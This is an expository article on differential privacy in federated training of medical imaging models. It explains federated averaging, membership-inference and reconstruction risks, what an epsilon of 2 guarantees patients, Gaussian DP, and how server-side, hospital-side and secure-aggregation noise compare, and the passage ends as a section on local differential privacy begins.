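# Differential privacy in federated medical learning: accuracy at epsilon near 2 and the demands of GDPR and HIPAA

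## What are federated learning and differential privacy?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several sites that keep their own data and send only changes to the model. A randomised calculation has differential privacy if each possible result is nearly as likely whether or not any one person's data is included. Hospitals have reason to want both. Suppose three hospitals want a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, but none has enough patients to train a good one alone, and they may not pool their records. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) names two laws behind such limits: HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, which requires safeguards for electronic health information, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, which protects health data more strictly than most other data. The problem is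 common in medicine, where the total number of patients may be large but their records are spread across many separate health systems (Boutros, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*).

Differential privacy is the older of the two ideas. A 2006 conference paper introduced the definition under the name "indistinguishability", and *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) is a revised version of that paper. Federated learning came a decade after the conference paper, when *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for mobile phones, whose photos and typed messages are often too private to collect in a data centre. In the same year, *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) showed how to train neural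 networks with a differential privacy guarantee, using a method now known as DP-SGD. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote the official US guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### One round of federated averaging

The participants in federated training are called clients. In the pneumonia example, each client is a hospital, and an aggregation server coordinates them. Training runs in rounds.

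The server opens a round by sending every hospital the same current model, which is in effect a long list of numbers, the model's parameters. Each hospital then trains this model on its own X-rays by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of images and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error on those images changes with each parameter. It moves the parameters a short step in the direction that reduces the error, then takes the next batch. A hospital with 6,000 images and batches of 50 makes 120 such steps in one pass through its data. When it has finished, it sends the changed parameters back, and the server averages what it receives:

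w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is the list of parameters from hospital k, n_k is the number of training examples at that hospital, and n is the total over all hospitals. If every patient contributes one X-ray, each hospital's weight, n_k/n, is its share of the patients. Suppose the three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patients, and for some parameter they return the values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80. The new value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

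Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks doesn't generally produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round begins with a common model. Letting each client take many training steps before it sends an update also reduces communication, because the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than one in which clients send a single gradient each time.

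Hospitals differ more than random samples would. Gorkhali and Shrestha give the example of a children's hospital, a rural clinic and a large city hospital. They warn that a model can improve for one site while getting worse for another, and that the overall average hides the difference.

### What updates and models give away

X-rays never leave their hospital in this scheme, but the updates it sends can still reveal information about the records used to compute them, sometimes easily. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple language model with one input per word, where the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. A hospital model with one input per diagnosis code would expose in the same way which codes occur in the hospital's records. Sums of many gradients from a deep image network are harder to decipher, though McMahan and colleagues acknowledge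 that attacks are still possible.

The finished model can also leak information about its training data, and to more people, because anyone with access to the model can probe it. Abadi and colleagues cite an attack that recovered images of faces from a facial recognition system just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. Recovering training data like this is called reconstruction. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record tries only to learn whether it was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) counts membership inference among the key threats to federated systems, and de Carvalho Bertoli (2026) tried it on models from a NIST exercise in genomic privacy. If hospitals trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that a person's record was in the training data would reveal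 their diagnosis.

A similar privacy problem has already arisen in genetics, without any machine learning. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) recounts that researchers used to publish group averages showing how common each of a great many gene variants was among the patients in a disease study. Other researchers then showed that someone with a person's DNA could in theory use these averages to work out whether that person was in the patient group, and so had the disease. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust ended public access to such data from the studies they fund.

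Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, solves part of the problem by ensuring that the server can read only the sum of the hospitals' updates, not any single one. The final model is the same as before, however, so an attacker can extract just as much from it. NIST therefore separates input privacy, which covers the data and updates during training, from output privacy, which differential privacy provides by limiting what anyone can learn about individuals from the trained model.

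### The definition

A definition of output privacy has to rule out attacks like this one, described by Dwork and Roth. A medical database answers only questions about large groups. An attacker who knows that Mr X is in the database asks how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named X have it. If the answers are 312 and 311, Mr X has the trait. Neither total reveals this on its own, but both are exact, so comparing them shows the effect of one patient's record.

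Differential privacy addresses this by comparing what a procedure does on two neighbouring datasets, which differ by one unit of data: the database with Mr X, for instance, and the same database without him. What counts as one unit is a choice (one image, one patient, one whole hospital), and NIST's *unit of privacy* is the usual name for it. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

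Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The symbols mean the following.

- M is the whole procedure from data to output. It may be a count with noise added, or an entire training run whose output is a model.
- S is any set of outputs that an observer might look for, such as "the count is above 311".
- Pr is the probability over the random choices inside M. The data themselves are fixed, and nobody has to assume anything about where they came from.
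- ε (epsilon) limits how much likelier an output can become when one unit of data enters or leaves. The limit is a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718, so a smaller epsilon means more privacy.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance on top of that factor.

Since D and D′ can trade places, the limit applies in both directions. It also holds for every pair of neighbours, so it is a worst-case guarantee. It holds even if an attacker knows every record except Mr X's, or planted the others. Published epsilon values may not be directly comparable, because some authors call two datasets neighbours when one record replaces another, whereas the definition above adds or removes one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding one, so the same procedure can have up to twice the epsilon under that convention.

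Delta needs to be very small. A method that publishes each patient's full record with probability delta, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the inequality even when epsilon is zero. With 10,000 patients and a delta of 1 in 10,000, it would expose one complete record per run on average. Dwork and colleagues use nearly the same method to argue against measuring privacy by additive differences alone, and they want delta to be much smaller than one over the number of people in the data.

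### Noise, sensitivity and clipping

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to calculate the true answer and add random noise. The amount of noise depends on the calculation's sensitivity, Δ, which is the most the true answer can change between neighbouring datasets. A count of patients with one diagnosis has a sensitivity of 1, because adding or removing a patient changes it by at most one.

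The Gaussian mechanism draws the noise from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The textbook formula for σ applies only when epsilon is below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved an exact condition for any epsilon. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

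where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below t. For the count, take Δ = 1 and try σ = 2 with ε = 2. The left side becomes Φ(−3.75) − 7.39 × Φ(−4.25), which is about 0.0000094. So noise with a standard deviation of 2 patients is just enough for an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 0.00001.

The hospital now publishes 312 plus or minus a few, and about 95% of the time the published figure is within 4 of the truth. If an attacker asks the two questions about Mr X, the noise in the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of about 2.8, well above the difference of 1 that a single patient makes. The figure is still useful to a doctor who wants to know roughly how common the trait is. The noise does not grow with the size of the database, so it matters little for a count in the hundreds but can obscure a count of 3. This favours large datasets,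 which gives hospitals another reason to train together.

The same example shows what delta does. If the true count is 312, a published value of 312 is only 1.13 times as likely as it would be if the true count were 311. Values far out in the tail distinguish the two counts better. Any value above 319.5 is more than e² times as likely under 312 as under 311, which breaks the limit set by epsilon alone. Such a value occurs in about one in 11,000 releases when the true count is 312. Delta can be as low as 1 in 100,000 because it has to cover only the part of that probability that exceeds e² times the corresponding probability under 311.

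Other quantities have no built-in limit on one patient's influence. Suppose the hospital counts X-rays that show pneumonia instead of patients. One patient may contribute two images and another forty. If the hospital counts at most five per patient, the sensitivity is 5, and the same guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of 10. The total also leaves out any images beyond a patient's fifth. A lower cap would reduce the noise but increase the undercounting.

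During model training, an unusual X-ray can produce a gradient of almost any length, so DP-SGD caps the length. At each step, Abadi and colleagues calculate a separate gradient for every example in a random group and shrink any gradient longer than a chosen limit C, the clipping norm, to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 is shortened to length 1 and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 0.7 is unchanged. They then sum the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, where σ is called the noise multiplier, divide by the group size and use the result for an ordinary training step. In a federation, either the hospitals or the server can clip the gradients and add the noise, and the choice affects who has to trust whom.

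### Later use and repeated releases

Two properties make the definition practical for a long training run. The first is post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does with the output can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the data. If a training run is differentially private, so are the resulting model's predictions and any smaller model derived from it.

The other is composition, which means that privacy losses add up when several releases draw on the same people. In the simplest calculation, the total epsilon is the sum of the separate epsilons. If a hospital answered the same count query 100 times, each time with fresh noise of standard deviation 2, an attacker could average the answers and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 0.2. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, two hospitals serve overlapping populations and each run an ε-private analysis without consulting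 the other. A patient with records at both has a guarantee of 2ε. Hospitals therefore need a privacy budget, which sets a total epsilon and delta for everything they release from a dataset. Every step of DP-SGD uses some of that budget.

### Facts about a population and facts about a person

Differential privacy still allows people to learn general facts, including facts that bear on a particular patient. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an attacker knows that Alice smokes and reads a differentially private study that finds a strong link between smoking and lung disease. The attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. This is new information about Alice and may well be correct, but the attacker would have concluded the same thing if her record had never been in the study.

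Dwork and Roth consider a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a study shows that smoking causes cancer, and they hold that the study leaked nothing about him. A study that could not teach such general facts would be worthless, as would a pneumonia model that could not apply what it had learned to new patients. Differential privacy limits only the effect of including a patient's own record. A hospital can tell the smoker that leaving his record out would have changed his odds of a higher premium by no more than the small amount that epsilon and delta allow.

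## What does epsilon 2 promise a patient?

At an epsilon of 2, the limit on how much one record can change the odds is fairly loose, because the factor e² is about 7.4. Suppose an insurer sets premiums with the help of a model that hospitals trained with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 0.00001. The noise added in training makes the model, and so the insurer's decision, partly random. If a smoker would have a 1% chance of a higher premium without his record in the training data, including it could raise that chance to at most 7.4%. A 10% chance could rise to as much as 74%. Many procedures with this epsilon and delta stay far below these limits, by an amount that depends on the shape of their noise.

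### What an attacker can come to believe

Suppose an attacker has every record in a training set except Mr X's and wants to know whether he was in it too. Before seeing the model, the attacker puts the probability that he was at p. The attacker then sees the output O, and Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

Pr[in | O] / Pr[out | O] = (Pr[O | in] / Pr[O | out]) × p / (1 − p)

The last fraction is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the attacker saw anything. The ratio in brackets compares how likely the output is with and without Mr X's record, and this is the ratio that differential privacy limits. If delta is zero, it can't exceed e^ε. Solving for the probability gives

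Pr[in | O] ≤ e^ε × p / (1 − p + e^ε × p)

For a prior belief of 50%, the prior odds are 1, so the new odds are at most 7.39 and the new probability is at most 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. For a prior belief of 1%, the odds rise from 1 / 99 to at most 7.39 / 99 = 0.0746, a probability of 6.9%. Beliefs can also fall, from 50% to as low as 12%. The limit loosens quickly as epsilon grows. The privacy blogger Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, calculates that at an epsilon of 5 a 10% suspicion can become 94% certainty. At an epsilon of 2, the same suspicion can rise to at most 45%.

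An attacker who was already 99% sure that a patient's record was in the training data could end up 99.9% sure, even though the model added almost nothing. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore argues that a data holder should look at the change in belief rather than the final belief.

Some procedures do reach the 88%. Ted describes randomised response, a survey method for embarrassing questions in which each person sometimes tells the truth and sometimes lets a coin decide between Yes and No. For an epsilon of 2, people tell the truth about 76% of the time and use the coin otherwise. They then say Yes 88% of the time if their true answer is Yes, and 12% of the time if it is No. Someone who was 50% sure that a person's true answer was Yes becomes 88% sure after hearing a Yes.

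Ted adds that the limits still hold for attackers who know less about the other records. This requires that Mr X's presence give no clue about who else is in the data. If a family of four always joins studies together, four records enter or leave at once, and the definition then allows a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. A study can also change an attacker's mind about a smoker who never took part. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) therefore compares the conclusions the same attacker might draw from a run with the person's record and a run without it. A limit on the difference between those conclusions can hold whatever the attacker knew beforehand. No useful study can limit how much every possible attacker's beliefs change from before the study to after it.

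### How often a membership guess can be right

Statisticians would treat the attack as a test. The attacker looks at the model and answers "in" or "out". The true-positive rate (TPR) is how often the answer is "in" when Mr X was in the data, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is how often it is "in" when he was not. The models that lead the attacker to answer "in" form a set of outputs, so the definition of differential privacy applies to them directly:

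TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Applying it to the "out" answers gives a second limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR)

With an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 0.00001, an attacker who wrongly identifies 1% of absent patients as present can correctly identify at most 7.4% of the patients who were present. The two limits meet at a false-positive rate of about 12% and a true-positive rate of about 88%. If a coin toss decided whether Mr X was in the data, the attacker could therefore be right 88% of the time, which matches the figure from Bayes' rule.

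Most patients are not in most training sets, and this matters for what an accusation is worth. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) puts the prior p into the test by calculating the share of "in" answers that are correct:

correct share = TPR / (TPR + FPR × (1 − p) / p)

With a prior of 1%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 7.4%, a person the attacker flags has a 6.9% probability of having been in the training data. So even in the worst case, about 93 of every 100 people flagged were not in the data.

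### Gaussian noise and the parameter mu

The pair (2, 0.00001) also describes the sickle cell count, to which the hospital added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. There the attacker has to decide whether the published number came from a bell curve centred on 311 or one centred on 312. Only the distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations of the noise, affects how hard this is:

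μ = Δ/σ = 1/2 = 0.5

The Greek letter μ (mu) is the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, or GDP, from *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). A procedure is μ-GDP if telling its outputs on neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a standard normal distribution or from the same distribution moved up by μ. For every attack on such a procedure,

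TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a probability back into the cut-off that produces it. Since μ is the Δ/σ in Balle and Wang's exact condition, that condition also converts a given epsilon and delta into a μ. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, give a table of such conversions, which lists a μ of 0.50 for an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 0.00001.

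If Mr X is as likely to be in the data as not, the attacker's best rule is to answer "in" when the published count is above 311.5. This rule is right with probability Φ(μ/2) = Φ(0.25) = 60%. To keep false positives to 1%, the attacker must raise the threshold to 315.65, which identifies only Φ(−2.33 + 0.5) = 3.4% of the patients who were present. The upper bounds from epsilon and delta alone were 88% for the probability of being right and 7.4% for the share of present patients identified.

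The gap arises because the Gaussian mechanism satisfies many pairs of epsilon and delta at once. The noisy count has an epsilon of 2 with a delta of 0.00001, but it also has an epsilon of 1 with a delta of about 0.007, and an epsilon of 0 with a delta of about 0.2. Each pair limits what the attacker can learn, and a report that gives only the first omits the other limits. Counts that shift the attacker's odds by more than a factor of 7.4 are very rare. In 19 of 20 releases that include Mr X, an attacker who began 50% sure that he was included ends up no more than about 72% sure.

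The 60% is an average over all releases, but an attacker can wait for the most revealing ones before claiming that a patient is present. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, calculate how often such claims can be correct when absent and present patients are equally common. At a μ of 0.5, an attacker who identifies only 1 in 100 of the present patients can be right in 81% of claims. One who identifies only 1 in 1,000 can be right in 86%. For these few patients, the Gaussian mechanism offers little more protection than the worst case.

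Unlike a single noisy count, DP-SGD adds noise at every training step and uses a random group of examples each time. Gomez and colleagues checked whether μ still describes the privacy of such a run well. For one published image classifier, trained for 2,000 steps with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 0.00001, a μ of 1.57 matched an attacker's exact error rates almost perfectly. At a 10% false positive rate, an attacker could identify at most 61% of the training examples, whereas the limit calculated from epsilon and delta alone is 99.95%. As a rule of thumb, they expect a good match when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps.

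None of this follows from epsilon and delta alone. A method that publishes every record with probability delta also satisfies the pair (2, 0.00001), but no value of μ describes it. Gomez and colleagues prove that such a method exists for any epsilon and any delta above zero. A hospital that receives only epsilon and delta can promise its patients the 88%, but it needs the noise settings or μ to promise the 60%.

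### Re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction

Membership is only one thing an attacker might want to know. In attribute inference, the attacker knows that a patient is in the data and wants a missing fact, such as a diagnosis. Singling out means finding a description that fits exactly one person in the dataset, and it is a necessary step towards re-identifying them. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that one formula limits all of these attacks, and reconstruction as well:

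success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The baseline is the attacker's best possible success rate without seeing the model. The function f is the procedure's trade-off function, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed members at each false-positive rate. For Gaussian noise, the right side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(baseline) + μ), which is the curve for membership guesses with the baseline in place of the false-positive rate.

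The proof assumes a strong attacker, who knows how the training works and has every record except the target's. For that record, the attacker knows only the possible values and their probabilities. The proof starts with a model that the hospitals trained without the record. This model contains no information about the record, so guesses based on it can't succeed more often than the baseline. The proof then adds the record to the training data. If the probability of getting a model that leads to a correct guess was q without the record, differential privacy ensures that it is at most 1 − f(q) with it, whatever the record contains. The last step averages over all possible records. Because the curve 1 − f bends downwards, the average of its values can't be higher than its value at the average, so the limit also holds for the attacker's average success rate.

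Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely diagnoses, so a guess made without the model is right 10% of the time. At a μ of 0.5, an attacker with the model can name the right diagnosis at most 22% of the time, while the bound from ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001 alone would allow 74%. If the attacker has to pick the patient's scan out of 1,000 equally likely candidates, the limit is about 0.5%. Whatever the success rate without the model, the model can raise it by at most 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, or about 20 percentage points.

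Kulynych and colleagues tested the sharper limit by training GPT-2, a small language model, to classify short texts as positive or negative. They allowed the chance of reconstructing a record to rise by at most 15 percentage points. Under an earlier method of calculating the risk, the model needed so much noise that its accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing between the two labels. The sharper limit allowed about 20% less noise at the same level of risk, and accuracy rose to 70%. Because the model started in a range where a little less noise helped a great deal, a hospital whose diagnostic model already works well should expect a smaller gain.

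They also reanalysed the state-level data of the 2020 US census, which had an epsilon of 10.6 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. Under the usual conversion from epsilon, an attacker could gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline. A more careful earlier method lowered that limit to 73 points, and the new method lowered it to 52. The Census Bureau can therefore prove much stronger protection than before, though a possible gain of 52 points is still a serious risk.

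The result depends heavily on the baseline, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make its risk look small by assuming that attackers know very little. Success rates can also hide harm to small groups. If 1% of patients have HIV, an attacker who guesses "no HIV" for everyone already has a baseline success rate of 99%, and the possible gain of one point is a poor measure of the danger to the few who are infected. All these figures apply to the unit of privacy, which may be one image rather than one patient.

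### Epsilon values from 1 to 10

In this table, the first three columns after epsilon show the worst case, ignoring delta. The last three are for Gaussian noise at a delta of 0.00001.

| Epsilon | Factor e^ε | A 50% belief can reach | A 1% belief can reach | μ | Best balanced guess is right | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27 | 55% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.50 | 60% | 3.4% |
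| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% | 0.72 | 64% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% | 1.67 | 80% | 26% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 2.00 | 84% | 37% |

Protection weakens as epsilon rises, with no sudden cutoff at 2 or any other value. Each extra unit of epsilon multiplies the possible change in odds by 2.7. With Gaussian noise, going from 2 to 3 raises the accuracy of the attacker's best balanced guess by only four percentage points. At 8, the worst-case columns show almost no protection for a patient. The Gaussian columns still show some, but an attacker who accepts 1% false positives might identify a quarter of the people in the training data.

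The number 2 also depends on the choice of delta, which has no effect on patients. Noise with a μ of 0.5 has an epsilon of 2 at a delta of 10⁻⁵, but Kulynych and Honkela give the same noise an epsilon of 2.3 at a delta of 10⁻⁶ and 2.7 at 10⁻⁸. Since delta should shrink as the number of patients grows, a large hospital network may have to report a higher epsilon than a small one for the same protection. Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹ even protects people slightly better than Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

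The stated epsilon also depends on how it is calculated. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) point out in *That which we call private* that better mathematics has sometimes lowered a procedure's stated epsilon by orders of magnitude without changing how much the procedure leaked. An epsilon of 8 in an old paper may therefore describe a similar amount of noise to an epsilon of 2 in a new one.

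The 2020 census shows how widely epsilon figures for the same release can differ. The Census Bureau announced an epsilon of 19.61 for the data that states use to redraw voting districts. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) traced this number to a sum of 17.14 for the data on persons and 2.47 for the data on housing. Combining the two parts before converting them to an epsilon gives 17.44. With a delta of zero, the epsilon that would limit an attacker's true-positive rate equally well is 4.25 at 1% false positives, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. For Gaussian noise with a μ of 0.5, the equivalent epsilons at those rates are about 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Terada and colleagues caution that each value holds only at its own false-positive rate, so a hospital couldn't call its procedure 0.9-differentially private on this basis.

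A hospital's policy might set epsilon at 2 with no delta, which Gaussian noise can never satisfy exactly. In that case, Kulynych and Honkela suggest a μ of one fifth of epsilon, here 0.4, which requires 25% more noise than epsilon 2 with a delta of 0.00001. They would accept one third of epsilon, or about 0.67, if the hospital is willing to ignore very rare events. The noise could then be 25% lower than with that delta.

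## Where is the noise added, and whose data does it hide?

A privacy guarantee with an epsilon of 2 can cover one image, one patient or a whole hospital. It can hold against everyone, including the aggregation server, or only against people who see the finished model. Both depend on who adds the noise and what they add it to. To compare four common designs, suppose ten hospitals have 1,000 patients each, with one X-ray per patient. At each training step, every hospital uses about 100 of its patients, for a total of about 1,000 gradients. As before, C is the clipping norm and σ is the noise multiplier.

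### Noise inside each hospital

Each hospital can run DP-SGD on its own records, so that nothing leaves it without noise. One round works as follows.

1. The server sends every hospital the current model.
2. Each hospital picks patients for the next step, including each one with a probability of 10%, independently of the others (Poisson sampling).
3. It takes a DP-SGD step with the chosen patients, dividing the noisy sum of their clipped gradients by 100, the expected number of patients.
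4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 an agreed number of times, it sends its parameters to the server, which averages them with the others.

Each hospital adds the noise before its parameters leave the site, so by post-processing the guarantee holds against the server, the other hospitals and anyone who later gets the model. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu et al., 2022) points out that joining the federation therefore incurs no more privacy loss than training alone with the same noise. Each hospital can also choose its own epsilon, which helps when hospitals fall under different laws. Patients have to trust only their own hospital, which already has their records, to add the noise correctly. The paper warns that if a hospital fails to do so, deliberately or not, the guarantee does not hold for its patients.

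*Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) lists uses of this method on tissue slides by Adnan and colleagues and on CT scans by Ziller and colleagues.

The drawback is that each hospital must hide every patient within its own small sum. At one hospital, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of σC/100. Averaging over ten hospitals reduces this to about σC/316, because independent errors partly cancel. Liu and colleagues saw this benefit in data from 23 roadside sensors that classify passing vehicles. With noise added, the shared model could beat models trained separately at each sensor, even though the separate models could win without noise. A hospital that later adapts the shared model to its own patients must keep adding noise, but can no longer reduce it by averaging with other hospitals' updates.

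The guarantee also requires each gradient to depend on only one example, since otherwise removing a patient would change the other patients' gradients too. This rules out some common techniques. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) notes that DP-SGD is incompatible with batch normalisation, which uses averages over the whole batch to rescale the values computed from each image. In *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem when they trained a model to match chest X-rays with radiology reports. One version of their training compared examples within each batch, and they state that their epsilon does not apply to that version.

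### Noise at the server

The server can add the noise instead. Each hospital trains without noise and sends its update Δ, the difference between its new parameters and those it received. The server shortens any update longer than C and computes

w_new = w + (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_10 + noise) / 10

where the noise again has standard deviation σC in every coordinate. Here C limits a hospital's whole update, whereas in DP-SGD it limits one patient's gradient. The guarantee therefore hides whether a hospital took part at all, along with everything in its records.

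*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) added this kind of protection to federated averaging, treating each user's data as one unit. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) applies it to banks and hospitals, with the institution as the unit. Liu and colleagues doubt that institution-level protection suits hospitals. They argue that the people in the records need protection more than the institutions do, and that laws may require a hospital's participation to be public.

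When the server adds the noise, it first sees every hospital's exact update, so patients have to trust it not to inspect, keep or lose those updates. *Privacy-Preserving and Trustworthy Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (2024) describes this as trusting a central manager. In *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025), each institution clips its own update and adds noise before sending it, so nobody has to rely on the server to add the noise.

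One advantage of hiding a whole hospital is that each round counts as a single release, however many steps the hospital takes within it. In DP-SGD, every step is a release. Over 50 rounds of one pass each, a hospital that takes 120 steps per pass makes 50 releases instead of 6,000.

With ten hospitals, though, the noise is very large. Its standard deviation in each coordinate of the averaged update is σC/10, so for a network with a million parameters, the total length of the noise is about √1,000,000 × σC/10, or 100σC. The averaged update itself can't be longer than C. With a σ of 1, the noise is therefore at least 100 times as long as the update, and with five hospitals it is at least 200 times as long. Random noise partly cancels over many rounds, but far too slowly to make up the difference. The guarantee requires this much noise because the model must look almost the same if a hospital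 leaves, even though one of five hospitals may contribute a fifth of the evidence.

With 10,000 phones in a round, the same calculation gives a noise length of 0.1σC. Phones also benefit from random sampling, because a service with millions of users can pick a few thousand for each round, and an attacker who doesn't know which phones took part learns less from the result. McMahan and colleagues found that, with enough users, differential privacy had a negligible effect on their language models' accuracy and mainly increased the computation. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) reports that Google uses differential privacy to train language models on devices. Federations of institutions are much smaller, and *ULDP-FL* (Kato, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) puts their usual size at 2 to 100 members. Hospitals usually all take part in every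 round, as Liu and colleagues note, so they can't count on the benefit of sampling.

### Shares of noise under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the hospitals' contributions, so no hospital needs to add enough noise to protect its own contribution by itself. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 3 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which is 17 for A and B, 8 for A and C, and 29 for B and C. In each pair, one hospital adds the secret number to its contribution and the other subtracts it.

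- A sends 5 + 17 + 8 = 30.
- B sends 3 − 17 + 29 = 15.
- C sends 4 − 8 − 29 = −33.

The server adds the messages and gets 12, the correct total, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. Real systems do this for every parameter, using arithmetic that wraps around at some large number, as hours do on a clock, so each message by itself looks completely random.

*Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (Heikkilä, Koskela and colleagues, 2020) combined this with DP-SGD. At each training step, every hospital clips its patients' gradients and sums them. It then adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²C²/N, where N is the number of hospitals, and sends the masked result. The variances of independent Gaussian noise add up, so the total noise has variance σ²C², the same as a trusted party would add if it had all the records.

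When ten hospitals share the noise, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σC. If each hospital added full noise, as in ordinary DP-SGD, the standard deviation would be √10 × σC, or about 3.2σC. Heikkilä and colleagues compared the two approaches on a standard set of small photographs at a delta of 0.00001. Sharing the noise gave much better accuracy than having each party protect its data alone, especially when epsilon was below 2, and the results were indistinguishable from those of a trusted party with all the data. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) reports a similar result for database queries: secure aggregation came within a small constant factor of the accuracy possible with a trusted party.

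Collusion weakens the guarantee because hospitals that work with the server know their own shares of the noise and can subtract them. If two of the ten do this, 80% of the variance remains. For a single release with a μ of 0.5, this raises μ to 0.56 and epsilon from 2 to about 2.3 at a delta of 0.00001. If nine hospitals collude against the tenth, μ rises to 1.58 and epsilon to about 7.5. Heikkilä and colleagues guard against T colluding parties by giving each hospital's noise a variance of σ²C²/(N − T − 1). With N = 10 and T = 2, each share has a variance of σ²C²/7, so the standard deviation of the total noise is 20% higher than without this protection.

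When a hospital drops out, its share of the noise is lost, so two absences out of ten have the same effect on the noise as two colluders. The masks also stop cancelling, and the server can't read the sum unless the protocol has a way to recover. Gorkhali and Shrestha say that hospitals need rules for whether to continue, wait or restart. Dropout is less of a problem for hospitals than for phones. *Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025) assumes that all institutions take part in every round. *DHSA* (2022) argues that protocols built for frequent dropout are a poor fit for institutions. Its example is a protocol that stays secure only if no more than half the parties collude, a guarantee it considers too weak for institutions.

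Privacy calculations for DP-SGD also give a stronger guarantee when patients are sampled at random, but this is valid only if nobody knows which patients a step used. Heikkilä and colleagues recommend that each hospital choose its own patients by Poisson sampling. A hospital that happens to choose nobody sends only noise, which looks like any other hospital's message. If the total sample size were fixed instead, a dishonest hospital could subtract its own count to learn how many records came from the others.

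The lower noise requires more communication, because the hospitals have to combine their gradients at every step instead of training separately for a whole pass. Heikkilä and colleagues reduced the amount of encrypted data by sending a random low-dimensional summary of each gradient. For a model with about 900,000 parameters and an epsilon of 1.7, this cut the data sent by several orders of magnitude with only a modest loss of accuracy.

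### Noise on every patient's contribution

Patients who don't trust even a hospital with their data can add noise to it before sending it, which is called local differential privacy. It applies the usual definition to a procedure that runs on one person's data, so the limit has to hold between any two possible values of that data.

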